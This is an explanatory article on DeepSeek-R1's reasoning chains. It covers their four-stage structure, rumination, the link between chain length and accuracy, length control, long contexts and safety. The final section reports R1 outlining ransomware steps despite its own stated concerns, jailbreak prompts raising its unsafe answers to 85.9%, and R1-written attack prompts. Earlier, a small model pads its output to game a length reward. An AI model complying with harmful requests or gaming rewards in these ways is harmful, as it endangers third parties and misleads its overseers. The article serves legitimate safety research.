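# DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology: a study of long reasoning chains

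## How DeepSeek-R1's reasoning became readable and how it is organised

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It is a reasoning model, trained to write out its working at length before it answers. This working is called the reasoning chain, and on a hard problem it can run to thousands of tokens. Tokens are the units in which a language model reads and writes text, and each is often a short word or part of a word.

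In April 2025, seventeen researchers led from the AI institute Mila and McGill University in Montreal posted *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a long study of these chains. They call the new field "thoughtology" and a single chain a "thought", without claiming that the chains resemble human thought. All measurements of R1 describe a model from January 2025, and far stronger models exist as of December 2026.

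Such a study was hard to do before R1. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, in *Learning to reason with LLMs*, it credited reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) with teaching the model to use its chain productively, but users could not read the chain. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the developer Simon Willison quotes the company's reasons: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chains. Willison took the second reason to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train on its chains, and he was unhappy about the decision to hide them. DeepSeek showed R1's chains in full and published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone with enough hardware could run it and collect as many chains as they liked.

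### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. DeepSeek made it by training the base version of DeepSeek-V3, its December 2024 model, with reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a program scored them. Training then made the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The score gave equal weight to whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning chain was between the right tags, but it did not assess how the model reasoned.

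This worked remarkably well. On AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics contest, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains grew steadily longer. At one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in them. But the chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore built R1 itself in four further steps:

1. It trained the V3 base model on a few thousand example chains in a conversational style.
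2. It ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for keeping the chain in one language.
3. It had the resulting model generate many answers, kept the good ones, added material such as ordinary writing tasks, and trained a fresh copy of the V3 base on the roughly 800,000 examples.
4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and safety. The safety score covered the chain as well as the answer.

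A typical chain opens with something like "Okay, so I've got this math problem here", a chatty style that R1 may have copied from its curated training examples. Marjanović and colleagues think DeepSeek likely filtered these examples heavily and even corrected some by hand, and they warn against reading human-like patterns as R1's own rediscovery of human reasoning. But the surge of "wait" appeared in R1-Zero, which had seen none of these examples, so some of the habit of rechecking probably comes from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek has disclosed too little about the data for anyone to say how much.

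### What the study covers

The revised version (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2026) appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in January 2026 and adds a first comparison with two newer models. In most experiments, the team ran the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters, at a temperature of 0.6 and with no limit on chain length. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is; at zero, the model always picks the most likely one.

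DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology describes every part of the work as an initial investigation. Some analyses rest on reading a small number of chains, and many of the quantitative ones use small datasets, partly because R1 was expensive to query. The paper acknowledges that this could affect statistical significance but expects that larger samples would not change the qualitative findings. Nearly all of the work concerns R1 alone, and several results lack a direct point of comparison because o1's chains were hidden.

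### Four stages

Marjanović and colleagues read chains by hand and concluded that R1 works through four stages. In one of their examples, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, and R1 has to find the total number of bolts. R1 first restates what it has to find, which is the problem definition. In the bloom cycle, its first pass through the problem, R1 splits the fibre into blue and white, adds 2 and 1, and reaches a provisional answer of 3. It then goes through reconstruction cycles, in which it rechecks or reinterprets its earlier work. Here it considers whether "half that much" could refer to something other than the blue fibre, and gets 3 again. In the final decision, R1 expresses confidence and gives the answer.

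To measure the stages, the team took 400 chains, 100 from each of four tasks: mathematics problems, questions that came with a passage of text, grammatically confusing sentences, and harmful requests. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, marked where each stage began and ended, using written rules and three hand-labelled examples per question. The team then inspected the labels but reported no agreement score, so it is unclear how often a second annotator would have chosen the same boundaries. The rules also specified that every chain has exactly one definition, one bloom and one final decision, which partly explains why R1's chains fit the scheme so neatly. The lengths of the stages are more informative than this fit.

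Chen, Wu and colleagues did measure agreement in a later study, *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025). They call the four-part scheme "rudimentary" and sort single reasoning steps into seventeen categories instead. They compared their automatic labels with those of human experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.811 over all steps, so finer labels are feasible, but it was only 0.594 when every category counted equally, because the labels for rare categories were less reliable.

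R1 spends about the same number of tokens defining the problem in every task, and the length of its final decision also varies little. Most of the difference in length between tasks comes from the reconstruction cycles. The bloom is usually the longest cycle, and later cycles tend to get shorter. On average, about every fifth reconstruction is longer, though the spacing varies a lot from problem to problem.

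Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, found compatible results using different categories. They compared five smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output with five ordinary models, on 100 tasks. Both groups spent similar shares of their text on restating the task and on plain deduction. The R1-trained models wrote nearly twice as many sentences, and a larger share of these backtracked or expressed uncertainty. GPT-4o did the labelling in both studies, so their results are not fully independent.

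### Rumination

Two worked problems show what happens in the reconstruction cycles. In the first, Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. When the download is 40% complete, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to start the download over. The first 80 GB takes 40 minutes, the restart takes 20, and the full download takes 100, so the answer is 160 minutes.

R1 first reaches the answer, 160, in its bloom cycle. It then checks whether the first 80 GB is really lost and confirms that it is. Next it considers whether Carla resumes where she left off, but the problem has her restart "from the beginning", so the answer is still 160. R1 returns to the same point several more times and always gets 160. Marjanović and colleagues call this rumination, after cows chewing the cud.

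The second problem is to count the ways 8 people can sit around a round table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas sit together and rotations count as the same seating. R1 first treats the trio as one block, which leaves six units around the table and 5! = 120 arrangements. It multiplies these by the 3! = 6 orders within the block to get the correct answer, 720. In cycle 2 (the bloom counts as cycle 0), R1 instead fixes Pierre's seat, puts Rosa and Thomas on either side of him, and gets 2 × 120 = 240. This misses the seatings with Pierre at either end of the trio. Counting all three of his possible positions gives 3 × 240 = 720. A long cycle like this one, which follows a new approach through to an answer, is a re-bloom. Cycle 13 is rumination, since R1 arrives at 240 again. In cycle 18 it starts on a formula and drops it, and in cycle 20 it re-blooms again and gets 480.

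R1 comments on its own confidence throughout such chains, but these comments don't reliably predict what it does next. It may say it is certain of a step and then re-examine it. DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology bases this on reading chains and does not count how often R1 stops reasoning after expressing confidence.

DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology measures rumination by the share of five-word sequences in a reasoning chain that are repeats, called the rumination rate. For example, the twelve words "so the total is 160 minutes so the total is 160 minutes" contain eight five-word sequences, and the last two have occurred before. If only the later occurrences count as repeats, the rate is 2/8, or 25%.

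The second measure is a normalised word entropy, which falls as the vocabulary gets more monotonous:

H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w) / log₂ N

Here N is the number of words in the text and p(w) is the fraction of those words that are w. A text of four different words has H = 1, "wait no wait no" has H = 0.5, and "wait wait wait wait" has H = 0.

On mathematics problems, repetition rises and entropy falls as the difficulty level increases. Chains that ended in wrong answers were also somewhat more repetitive, and rumination appeared again in chains about confusing sentences.

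Harder problems tend to produce longer chains, and the longer a text is, the more likely it is that any given five words have already occurred in it, so length alone could explain some of the rise in rumination with difficulty. Dividing by log₂ N does not remove this effect. A text that draws its words at random from 1,000 equally common ones does not ruminate, yet its H falls from just under 0.9 at 2,000 words to about 0.76 at 8,000, because the numerator levels off while the denominator keeps growing. Length therefore probably accounts for some of the reported trend, but probably not all of it, since across the four tasks the rumination rate did not track chain length or the time spent in reconstruction. The study does not compare equally long stretches of easy and hard chains, which would settle the matter.

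### Most rechecking changes nothing

The download problem may not be typical. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, October 2025) tested the pattern on eight reasoning models, with 3,427 chains from each on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked every line that stated an answer to the problem, and human checkers judged 94% of a sample of these marks correct. The study counted everything after the first stated answer as reflection.

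Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases less than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of a model's tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. For the May 2025 update of R1, one of the eight models, 89.1% of first answers and 90.6% of final answers were right. Chen and colleagues likewise found that double-checks after an answer were mostly shallow. When they explicitly prompted for a richer kind of reflection, 43 of 62 previously failed self-corrections succeeded, so the weakness may lie in the kind of checking models do by default.

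Kang and colleagues also report that models reflect more on easy problems than on hard ones. This and the finding that repetition rises with difficulty can both be true, because they rest on different measures. The updated R1 stated an answer 6.3 times per chain on MATH-500, an easier set, and 3.7 times on AIME 2024, though two of the eight models did not state more answers on the easier set. All eight wrote more tokens after their first answer on AIME than on MATH-500. For the updated R1, the figures were about 3,450 and 2,200. The rumination rate also covers the whole chain, so it can include a model going over the same failed approach many times before it states any answer, which Kang and colleagues do not count as reflection. Neither team applied both measures to the same chains.

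Training on rechecking improves accuracy, even though rechecking rarely changes the answer. The same team fine-tuned two ordinary models on chains cut off after one to six stated answers, keeping the total amount of training text equal. Training on chains with six answers gave about 4 points higher accuracy than training on chains with one, and nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. The team guesses that rechecking exposes the student model to several routes to the same solution.

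### Why models repeat themselves

One proposed cause is a bad first guess. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models, including R1, answer each question 64 times without a reasoning chain, then measured the gap between these answers and the one the model gave after reasoning. On a set of logic questions, R1's chains averaged 4,214 tokens for the half of the questions with the larger gap and 2,966 for the other half.

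In the two smaller models that Dang and colleagues plot, the text up to the first answer was about equally long whatever the gap, and the extra length came afterwards. They offer this as evidence against the possibility that hard questions simply cause both bad guesses and long chains. In a smaller R1-trained model, they also deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the first answer appeared. The remaining text shrank by 31% to 53%, and accuracy held up or improved. That fits the download chain, where R1 keeps going back to the wording of the question.

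In extreme cases, a model repeats the same passage until it reaches its length limit. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) traces such loops to errors in learning. Suppose that at some point in the training text, the next step is a real advance 70% of the time and a restatement of a known fact 30% of the time. If the model cannot tell the right advance from four wrong ones, it splits the 70% evenly among all five, giving each 14%. Restating is then the most likely single step, at 30%, so a model at temperature zero always chooses it. Loops can also arise without this difficulty, because the model repeats small errors of judgement whenever a similar choice comes up.

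Their observations fit this account. At temperature zero, a small model looped in 30% of its responses to AIME problems, while its larger teacher model looped in 4%. The small model looped more often on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%). A higher temperature removed most loops, but the small model's chains remained longer than its teacher's.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, put more weight on what happens within the chain. They wrote 700 problems designed to provoke loops. Loops of repeated sentences typically began at an impasse, with a burst of words such as "but" and "wait". The model first restated the same ideas in new words and only later repeated itself verbatim. From then on, its attention (the mechanism that weighs earlier tokens when choosing the next one) concentrated on the most recent text, which was already repetitive and so led to more repetition.

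Duan and colleagues find no significant link between model size and looping, whereas Pipis and colleagues find that smaller models loop more. Duan and colleagues' figures are mixed. The looping rate falls from 62% to 56% to 50% across three R1-trained models of increasing size, but stays near 30% across three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Neither team tested the original R1, so their explanations apply to its milder rumination only by analogy.

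### Do other models share the structure?

For the journal version, Marjanović and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on two newer open-weight models, a large Qwen3 model and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. On MATH-500, Qwen3's chains have the same four stages as R1's, the same use of "Wait" and "Hmm", and cycles that get shorter with occasional re-blooms. The chains are longer than R1's, with a relatively longer bloom. The researchers describe gpt-oss's chains as quite different: brief, task-oriented and without reconstruction cycles.

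The gpt-oss result is uncertain. The model has low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort, which change how long its chains are, and the paper does not state which was used. The one example printed as the model's chain consists of neatly typeset equations, short instructions to a reader and a boxed result, so it looks much more like a finished answer than working. Figures for the smaller gpt-oss-20b also give reason to doubt the result. Kang and colleagues found that it stated an answer about three times per chain on MATH-500 and wrote about 390 tokens after the first one, against about 2,200 for the updated R1. The smaller model therefore does recheck its answers, but much more briefly than R1. Whether the 120b model really skips the stage will remain unclear until someone labels its actual chains at a known effort setting.

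## Whether longer reasoning gives better answers

In early 2025, the main argument for letting a model write thousands of tokens was test-time scaling, the idea that a model should answer a question better if it uses more computation, for instance by writing a longer chain. Marjanović and colleagues trace the idea to OpenAI's announcement of o1 and note that later reasoning models showed the same effect. Stated carefully, the claim is that a longer chain may eventually let a model solve problems it cannot solve with a short one.

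R1-Zero's chains grew longer as its accuracy rose during training, which seemed to fit the idea that longer reasoning gives better answers. But training also changed the model itself, so this doesn't show whether the finished model does better when its chains are longer. DeepSeek had not tested that for R1-Zero or R1.

### The sweet spot

Marjanović and colleagues gave R1 the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and sampled 50 chains for each, at temperature 1.0 with a cap of 32,000 tokens. They sorted each problem's chains into five bins by length and calculated the share of correct answers in each bin. On several problems, accuracy rose with length, reached a peak and then fell. They found the same pattern in the average over all 30 problems, after rescaling the lengths so that each problem's shortest chain counted as 0 and its longest as 1. They call the best range of lengths for a problem its sweet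 spot.

The 50 chains for each problem were split into five bins, so each bin held ten on average, and the bins for the shortest and longest chains probably held fewer. With ten chains, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The curve for any single problem is therefore imprecise, and the average over all 30 problems is stronger evidence.

"DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology" also tested R1 on multiplying whole numbers, using 40 pairs of numbers for each size and six reasoning chains per pair. R1 always succeeded on numbers of up to 6 digits and almost always failed above 12 digits, whatever the length of the chain. Accuracy rose and then fell with chain length only for numbers of 7 to 11 digits.

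Chains that led to right answers were also much shorter on average than those that led to wrong ones, both on AIME and on two easier sets, MATH-500 and GSM8K (grade-school word problems). But on the easier sets the team sampled only one chain per problem, so the difference there arises partly because hard problems produce both longer chains and more errors. Since wrong chains are longer, their somewhat higher rumination rates are only weak evidence that rumination does harm.

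Marjanović and colleagues suggest two reasons why very long chains do badly, and illustrate each with an example. R1 may start down a wrong path and keep trying until it gives up, or it may find the right answer, wrongly reject it while checking, and end with a different one. Stopping the chain early only saves tokens in the first case, but in the second it preserves the right answer if done before R1 rejects it.

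DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology says that its results are not evidence against test-time scaling. It argues that a problem may still need a long reasoning chain, but that each problem has a length beyond which more reasoning does not help.

### Long because wrong, or wrong because long

Comparing reasoning chains for the same problem controls for differences between problems, but not between attempts. Attempts that go badly tend to run longer than those that go well.

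Accuracy can fall as chains get longer even when the extra reasoning helps. Suppose R1 writes 100 chains for one problem. In 70 of them it finds a good approach at once and finishes within 6,000 tokens, and 63 of those are right. In the other 30 it gets stuck and continues to 15,000 tokens, and 10 of those are right. Accuracy is 90% for the short chains and 33% for the long ones, but stopping every chain at 6,000 tokens would lose the 10 correct answers from the long chains and lower overall accuracy from 73% to 63%.

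The 32,000-token cap could add to the fall in accuracy. The team describes the experiment without explaining how it scored chains that reached the cap. These chains have no final answer, so they probably counted as wrong. The cap probably affected few chains, though, because R1's chains on AIME averaged only about 8,000 tokens in another of the team's experiments.

To test the effect of length directly, the team stopped R1 after 64, 256, 512, 768 or 1,024 tokens on GSM8K problems and made it answer at once. Without a limit, R1 averaged 1,388 tokens on these problems. The team could cut its output by nearly half with little loss of accuracy, so much of the length was unnecessary. But the reported benefit is lower cost, not better answers, and GSM8K is easy for R1. The team did not cut chains short on AIME, where it had found the peak in accuracy.

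### Later comparisons of long and short chains

In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (May 2026), Zhai, Yan and colleagues reported a similar curve for R1 on 150 problems from MATH-500. They sampled three chains per problem and sorted all 450 into tenths by length. Accuracy rose from 80% in the shortest tenth to a peak of 93.3%, then fell to 44.4% in the longest. The longest tenth contains mostly chains for the hardest problems, so the curve is weak evidence for an ideal chain length.

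Zhai and colleagues describe the effect as essentially absent in Qwen3-30B-Thinking, a newer and smaller model, but their figures are less clear. Accuracy falls from 100% in the second-shortest tenth of chains to 68.9% in the second-longest, then rises to 84.4% in the longest. Each tenth has only 45 chains, so the rise could be due to chance.

The stated cap of 8,192 tokens may also explain part of the contrast. The longest tenth of R1's chains averaged 4,525 words, and mathematical text often takes close to two tokens per word, so many of those chains may have hit the cap before reaching an answer. The cap evidently did not apply to Qwen3 in the same way, because the longest tenth of its chains averaged 8,898 words, which cannot fit within 8,192 tokens.

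The journal version of DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology repeats the original AIME analysis on a larger, 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and on gpt-oss-120b. In both, accuracy rose, peaked and then fell as chains got longer, and right answers again came from shorter chains on average. This does not contradict Zhai and colleagues, who pooled chains for different and mostly easier problems. Marjanović and colleagues compared chains within each AIME problem, which is a better way to find a sweet spot, but still doesn't show whether the extra length caused the wrong answers or resulted from reasoning that had already gone wrong.

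In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed in September that the pattern is concentrated in questions of medium difficulty. They sampled 64 chains per question from three small Qwen3 models on GSM8K and MATH-500, and compared each chain's length with that of the correct chains for the same question. On questions that a model solved 25% to 75% of the time, accuracy peaked near the average length of the correct chains and fell for shorter and longer chains. Accuracy stayed high at almost every length on easier questions and stayed low on harder ones.

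That matches R1's multiplication results, and some of it is simple arithmetic. The smallest model solved 284 of its 396 easy MATH-500 questions in all 64 attempts, so its accuracy on those cannot vary with length. He and colleagues also trained this model with a reward for shorter chains, and its accuracy then improved on a notable fraction of the questions it had solved only sometimes. This is better evidence that excess length hurts accuracy, although the training may have changed more than length.

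### Stopping chains partway

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, October 2026) is the most direct later test. It tested six open models: gpt-oss-20b, two Qwen3 models and three models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. Each model generated 16 chains for each of 963 questions. The researchers cut every chain off at points roughly 256 tokens apart and generated 16 answers from each point, which shows how accuracy changes along a single chain.

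The questions came from AIME (2024 to 2026), MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and LiveCodeBench (programming). The figures below are averages over the six models.

| Question set | Right with no chain | Right with the full chain | Loss from best cut-off point to full chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 13.1% | 67.2% | 4.9 points |
| MATH-500 | 69.1% | 94.6% | 1.8 points |
| GPQA-Diamond | 37.0% | 63.2% | 17.0 points |
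| LiveCodeBench | 25.8% | 62.1% | 12.4 points |
| Average | 36.3% | 71.8% | 9.0 points |

Reasoning helps these models, and it helps most on the hardest mathematics. Qwen3-30B-Thinking got 1.8% of AIME questions right without a reasoning chain and 85.3% with one, after writing 15,649 tokens on average. This comparison may slightly overstate the benefit, since models trained to write chains may be unusually bad at answering without them. Most of the benefit comes early in the chain. On average, 64.3% of a chain's tokens came after the point of highest accuracy. Most late steps had no effect, and among those that had one, harmful steps became more common relative to helpful ones.

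The 9-point loss is probably an overestimate. Guan and colleagues picked the best cut-off in each chain after seeing the results, and with only 16 answers per cut-off, some look good by luck. A chain whose true accuracy was 50% at all of 40 cut-offs would still show a best accuracy of about 76%. Their own checks support this, since the loss fell from 11.1 points with 4 answers per cut-off to 9.9 with 8 and 9.0 with 16, and it would probably fall further with more.

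Another calculation in DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology comes closer to testing a sweet spot for each problem. It applies the best single token cap for each question, again chosen with hindsight, to all 16 chains. Average accuracy rose from 72.3% to about 76%, compared with about 81% when every chain had its own stopping point. Choosing the right maximum length for a problem therefore adds at most about 4 percentage points here. Much of the remaining gain depends on how a particular chain goes, which can't be predicted from the problem alone.

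*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, June 2026) reports a much larger figure. The study also cut chains at successive steps, and counted a question as solved if the model gave the right answer at any of them. For a Qwen3 model on AIME 2025, stopping at the first right answer would raise accuracy from 58.3% to 91.7%. But these chains averaged 372 steps, which gave the model hundreds of chances to be right once. A model that wavers between several candidates will sometimes name the right one without having settled on it. Choosing where to stop also requires the true answer, as Caldarella and colleagues acknowledge.

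Longer reasoning looks less harmful when judged by the answers that models state unprompted. In the results of Kang and colleagues described earlier, the May 2025 update of R1 was right slightly more often in its final answers than in its first ones. R1 does sometimes reject a right answer, but this version more often corrected a wrong one. Together with the modest gain from using the best cap for each question, this suggests that most of the fall in the AIME curve comes from chains that were already going wrong.

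Practical rules for stopping early have mostly saved tokens but lowered accuracy. On questions with images, Caldarella and colleagues stopped models once their answer had stayed the same for two steps. This cut chains from 17.2 steps to 5.1, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2%. Zhai and colleagues tried a simpler rule on R1, stopping when the last number mentioned was the same in two consecutive steps. This removed 68% of the words but more than halved accuracy, because R1 often restates an intermediate result before it finishes the calculation.

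### Controlling the length

To test whether a user can set the length of R1's reasoning, Marjanović and colleagues asked it to solve AIME problems in about 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, to stay within 100 tokens of the target, and to take the budget "very seriously". R1 wrote about 8,000 tokens regardless of the target. Raising the target from 1,000 to 2,000 lengthened its responses by about 20%, and raising it from 2,000 to 32,000 added only another 5%. Accuracy did not correlate with the target. R1 mentioned the budget in only one of its chains, and two other wordings of the request worked no better.

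This is not very surprising, since R1's training for reasoning rewarded correct answers and formatting regardless of length. Zhai and colleagues make the point mathematically. Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p and one success is enough. The chance of success after n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which rises with n. If p is 0.3, it is 97.2% after 10 attempts and 99.9% after 20. Without a penalty for using more tokens, stopping before success is never the best policy. The proof assumes that progress is never lost, so it helps explain why chains are long but not why some end up worse.

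Marjanović and colleagues then tried adding length to the reward:

R′ = R_format + R_correctness + λR_length

Here λ sets the weight of the length term, and they used λ = 1. They tested two versions of that term, with L as the budget given in the prompt:

- MaxLength gives 1 if the response is shorter than L, and 0 otherwise.
- MaxDiff gives 1 if the response is within 100 tokens of L, and 0 otherwise.

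The test model was a Qwen2.5 base model with 3 billion parameters, much smaller than R1. It had to combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. With MaxLength, it learned to write very short responses that met the budget but were not very useful. This was predictable, because a wrong answer within the budget gets the same reward as a right one that exceeds it.

MaxDiff worked better. The team trained the model for longer and gradually narrowed the permitted error from 600 tokens to 100, so that the model could learn the task first. Of the versions tested, only this one followed its budget consistently and became more accurate when given more tokens. Controlling length still reduced accuracy compared with a model trained on the original reward. The experiment covers one small model and one arithmetic game, so the size of this reduction may not carry over to R1.

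In one printed example, the trained model makes 18 from 73, 91 and 36 in about 300 tokens. It first tries (73 − 91) + 36, which is a correct solution, but miscalculates the result as 28 and moves on. It then finds (36 + 73) − 91, repeats the sum several times, and writes that it has stayed within 300 tokens. Marjanović and colleagues take this statement as a sign that the model is aware of its token use, but it does not show that the model can count its tokens, and the repeated sums look like padding, which the reward encourages.

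Developers have since built control of reasoning length into their models. OpenAI's gpt-oss has low, medium and high effort settings, while other models are trained to vary the length by question. Caldarella and colleagues tested one of these, DualMind-VLM, which takes questions with images and is trained to reason through some and answer others directly. It averaged 11.2 reasoning steps with 66.3% accuracy, compared with 23.4 steps and 66.6% for a similar model trained to reason more.

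Rewarding a model for the length of its chains can backfire, though. When He and colleagues rewarded a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for short chains, the chains shrank at first and then grew again, mainly because wrong answers got longer. Rewarding long chains produced longer ones, but late in training the extra text became increasingly repetitive.

Their alternative decides separately for each question whether to reward shorter or longer responses. During training, the model writes 16 responses to a question, and the method compares the accuracy of the shorter half with that of the longer half. It rewards whichever length did better, and ignores length if there is no difference. On four sets of mathematics problems, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 57.4% with 6,907 tokens, against 54.8% with 7,767 tokens after the same training without a length reward. Before this training, the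 model averaged 52.7% with 11,078 tokens, but the test had a cap of 16,384 tokens and its chains on AIME 2025 averaged almost 13,000. Many of those chains were probably cut off, so some of the improvement from training may come from finishing within the cap.

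## Long or misleading texts, harmful requests and the language of the question

The mathematics problems in the earlier experiments were short and clearly stated. In everyday use, a model also gets long documents, passages with mistakes, requests it should refuse and questions in many languages. Marjanović and colleagues tested R1 on all of these, mostly with small samples.

### Long texts

A reasoning model has to handle long texts even when the question is short, because it must keep track of its own reasoning chain. To test simple retrieval, the team had GPT-4o invent 100 personal facts, such as a user's belief that the snooze button exists to test human willpower. They hid each fact in a different text of 120,000 tokens and asked R1 about it. R1 found 95 of them. According to the team, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is not a reasoning model, does this kind of task perfectly.

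A gap of five in 100 is small, but some of R1's failures were strange. In one, R1 began to restate the question, broke off mid-sentence, wrote part of a Chinese programming tutorial and never finished its chain. The team describes R1 as "overwhelmed" in such cases, but calls the observation anecdotal and gives no count.

Two further tests required reasoning over long texts. CHASE-QA has 671 questions whose answers are spread over several documents, about 6,000 tokens in all. CHASE-Code has 500 programming tasks set in existing codebases of about 17,000 tokens.

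| Test | R1 | V3 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHASE-QA | 45.2% | 33.8% | 63.2% |
| CHASE-Code | 36.6% | 36.6% | 38.2% |

R1 did much better than V3 on questions about long documents, though it still trailed Gemini by 18 points. Many of R1's errors were incomplete answers. DeepSeek also reports in *DeepSeek-R1* that R1 outscored V3 on FRAMES, another test of this kind, with 82.5% against 73.3%.

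Marjanović and colleagues infer from the tie on CHASE-Code that reasoning ability does not significantly help with large codebases. That may be too general, because DeepSeek reports 49.2% for R1 and 42.0% for V3 on SWE-bench Verified, which also uses whole codebases.

The team also tested whether R1 could repeat something it wrote before a long chain. They asked it to state a historical fact, solve ten AIME problems and then repeat the fact. In 15 of 50 attempts, R1 never stated a fact at the start. In the other 35, it repeated the fact correctly nearly 85% of the time. Some of the failures were again gibberish. The team did not run the test with easier problems in between, so it's unclear how much the length of the chain contributed.

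### False and irrelevant passages

A model is faithful to its context if its answer follows the text it was given, even when that text is false. (Researchers also call a reasoning chain "faithful" if it reflects how the model reached its answer.) For each of 100 factual questions, the team had a smaller version of GPT-4o write a false passage and an irrelevant one.

When given a false passage, R1 gave the passage's answer 78% of the time, as often as V3. When given an irrelevant passage, R1 replied "I don't know" in 94% of cases and V3 in 93%. So reasoning took time but made almost no difference to the outcome. R1's responses were about six times as long with an irrelevant passage (1,311 tokens on average) as with a false one (219).

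One question is where you cross the Arctic Circle in Norway, and the false passage puts the crossing at Oslo. R1 writes in its chain that Oslo lies at about 60°N, far south of the Arctic Circle at about 66.5°N, and that the passage may contain an error. It then concludes that the question is about the passage and answers "Oslo".

Whether this is a fault depends on what the user wanted. The team's printed prompt tells the model to give a short answer based on the passages, or to say "I don't know" if they don't contain one, so "Oslo" is a reasonable reply. It would be a poor reply to someone who wanted to know about Norway, because the warning appears only in the chain. When R1 got an irrelevant passage about Norway's landscapes and culture, it ignored the instruction to say "I don't know" and correctly placed the crossing near Saltfjellet, in the north, which the test counts as a failure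 to decline.

The 78% mostly measures how well the model follows the prompt. A better test of gullibility would use the same false passages but ask for the truth, or leave room for the model to comment.

### Mislabelled examples

The team next gave R1 short extracts from film reviews, 16 labelled "Positive" and 16 labelled "Negative", followed by one more for it to label. The prompt contained no instructions. The team then swapped some of the example labels and measured how often R1 still gave the true label on 100 test extracts.

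| Wrong labels in the examples | R1 gives the true label | Average chain length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 407 tokens |
| 25% | 94% | 769 tokens |
| 50% | 74% | 1,542 tokens |
| 75% | 30% | 2,412 tokens |
| 100% | 6% | 1,184 tokens |

The 6% in the last row is arguably a success. When every label is swapped and there are no other instructions, the obvious rule is to give the opposite label, and R1 did so 94% of the time.

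Chains were three times as long at 75% as at 25%, although one simple rule fits three quarters of the examples in both cases. Inconsistency among the examples would alone make chains equally long at those two levels and longest at 50%, so labels that contradict what R1 has learned about language seem to lengthen its chains too. The longest chains came where both problems were present. In one of these, R1 tries to explain the labels by whether the number of e's in each extract is odd or even.

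### Harmful requests

HarmBench is a public set of requests that a model should refuse. Marjanović and colleagues gave 200 of them to four models and had Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judge the answers. It marked 30% of R1's answers as harmful, compared with 18% for V3, 13.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.5% for Gemma-2-9B. The last two are much smaller models from Meta and Google. The published percentages imply these counts for R1 and V3:

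| Type of request | Requests | Harmful answers, R1 | Harmful answers, V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, drugs | 28 | 13 | 1 |
| Cybercrime | 40 | 17 | 14 |
| Misinformation | 34 | 20 | 17 |
| Illegal activity | 58 | 7 | 2 |
| General harm | 21 | 2 | 1 |
| Harassment | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | 60 | 36 |

Half of the difference comes from the 28 requests in the first row. On the other 172, R1 gave 47 harmful answers and V3 gave 35, a gap that could be partly chance.

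The team describes R1 as refusing a request about ransomware, but the answer they print opens with a legal warning and then outlines the steps. In its reasoning chain, R1 writes that this is a serious crime and that it will go ahead with warnings because the user wants the steps. Attack prompts that R1 wrote also raised the rate of harmful answers in every model the team tested.

DeepSeek's own safety tests, published with the 2025 *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1*, confirm the gap on a larger sample. On 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, GPT-4o judged 25.2% of R1's answers unsafe and 17.6% of V3's. DeepSeek's online service adds a filter, which checks conversations for certain keywords and has V3 review any that match. With the filter, R1's unsafe share fell to 8.5%, while its refusals rose from 5.6% to 27.3%. People who run the downloaded weights have no such filter unless they add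 one.

DeepSeek also ran HarmBench. Without the filter, V3 got a safety score of 67% and R1 only 35%. R1's score rose to 58% when its chains were hidden, so much of the harmful material was probably in the chains. DeepSeek blames R1's low score on copyright requests, such as those for song lyrics. That can't explain the result of Marjanović and colleagues, because none of their six categories covers copyright.

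R1 was far weaker against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. When DeepSeek added jailbreak instructions to its questions, R1's share of unsafe responses rose from 25.2% to 85.9%, and V3's from 17.6% to 36.4%. With the filter on, R1's share was 4.3%, but the system refused 87.3% of the questions. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post by a researcher who published a critique of the *Nature* paper, calls the safety tests thorough but objects that they are static, while real attackers adapt. If so, 85.9% may understate the risk from a determined attacker.

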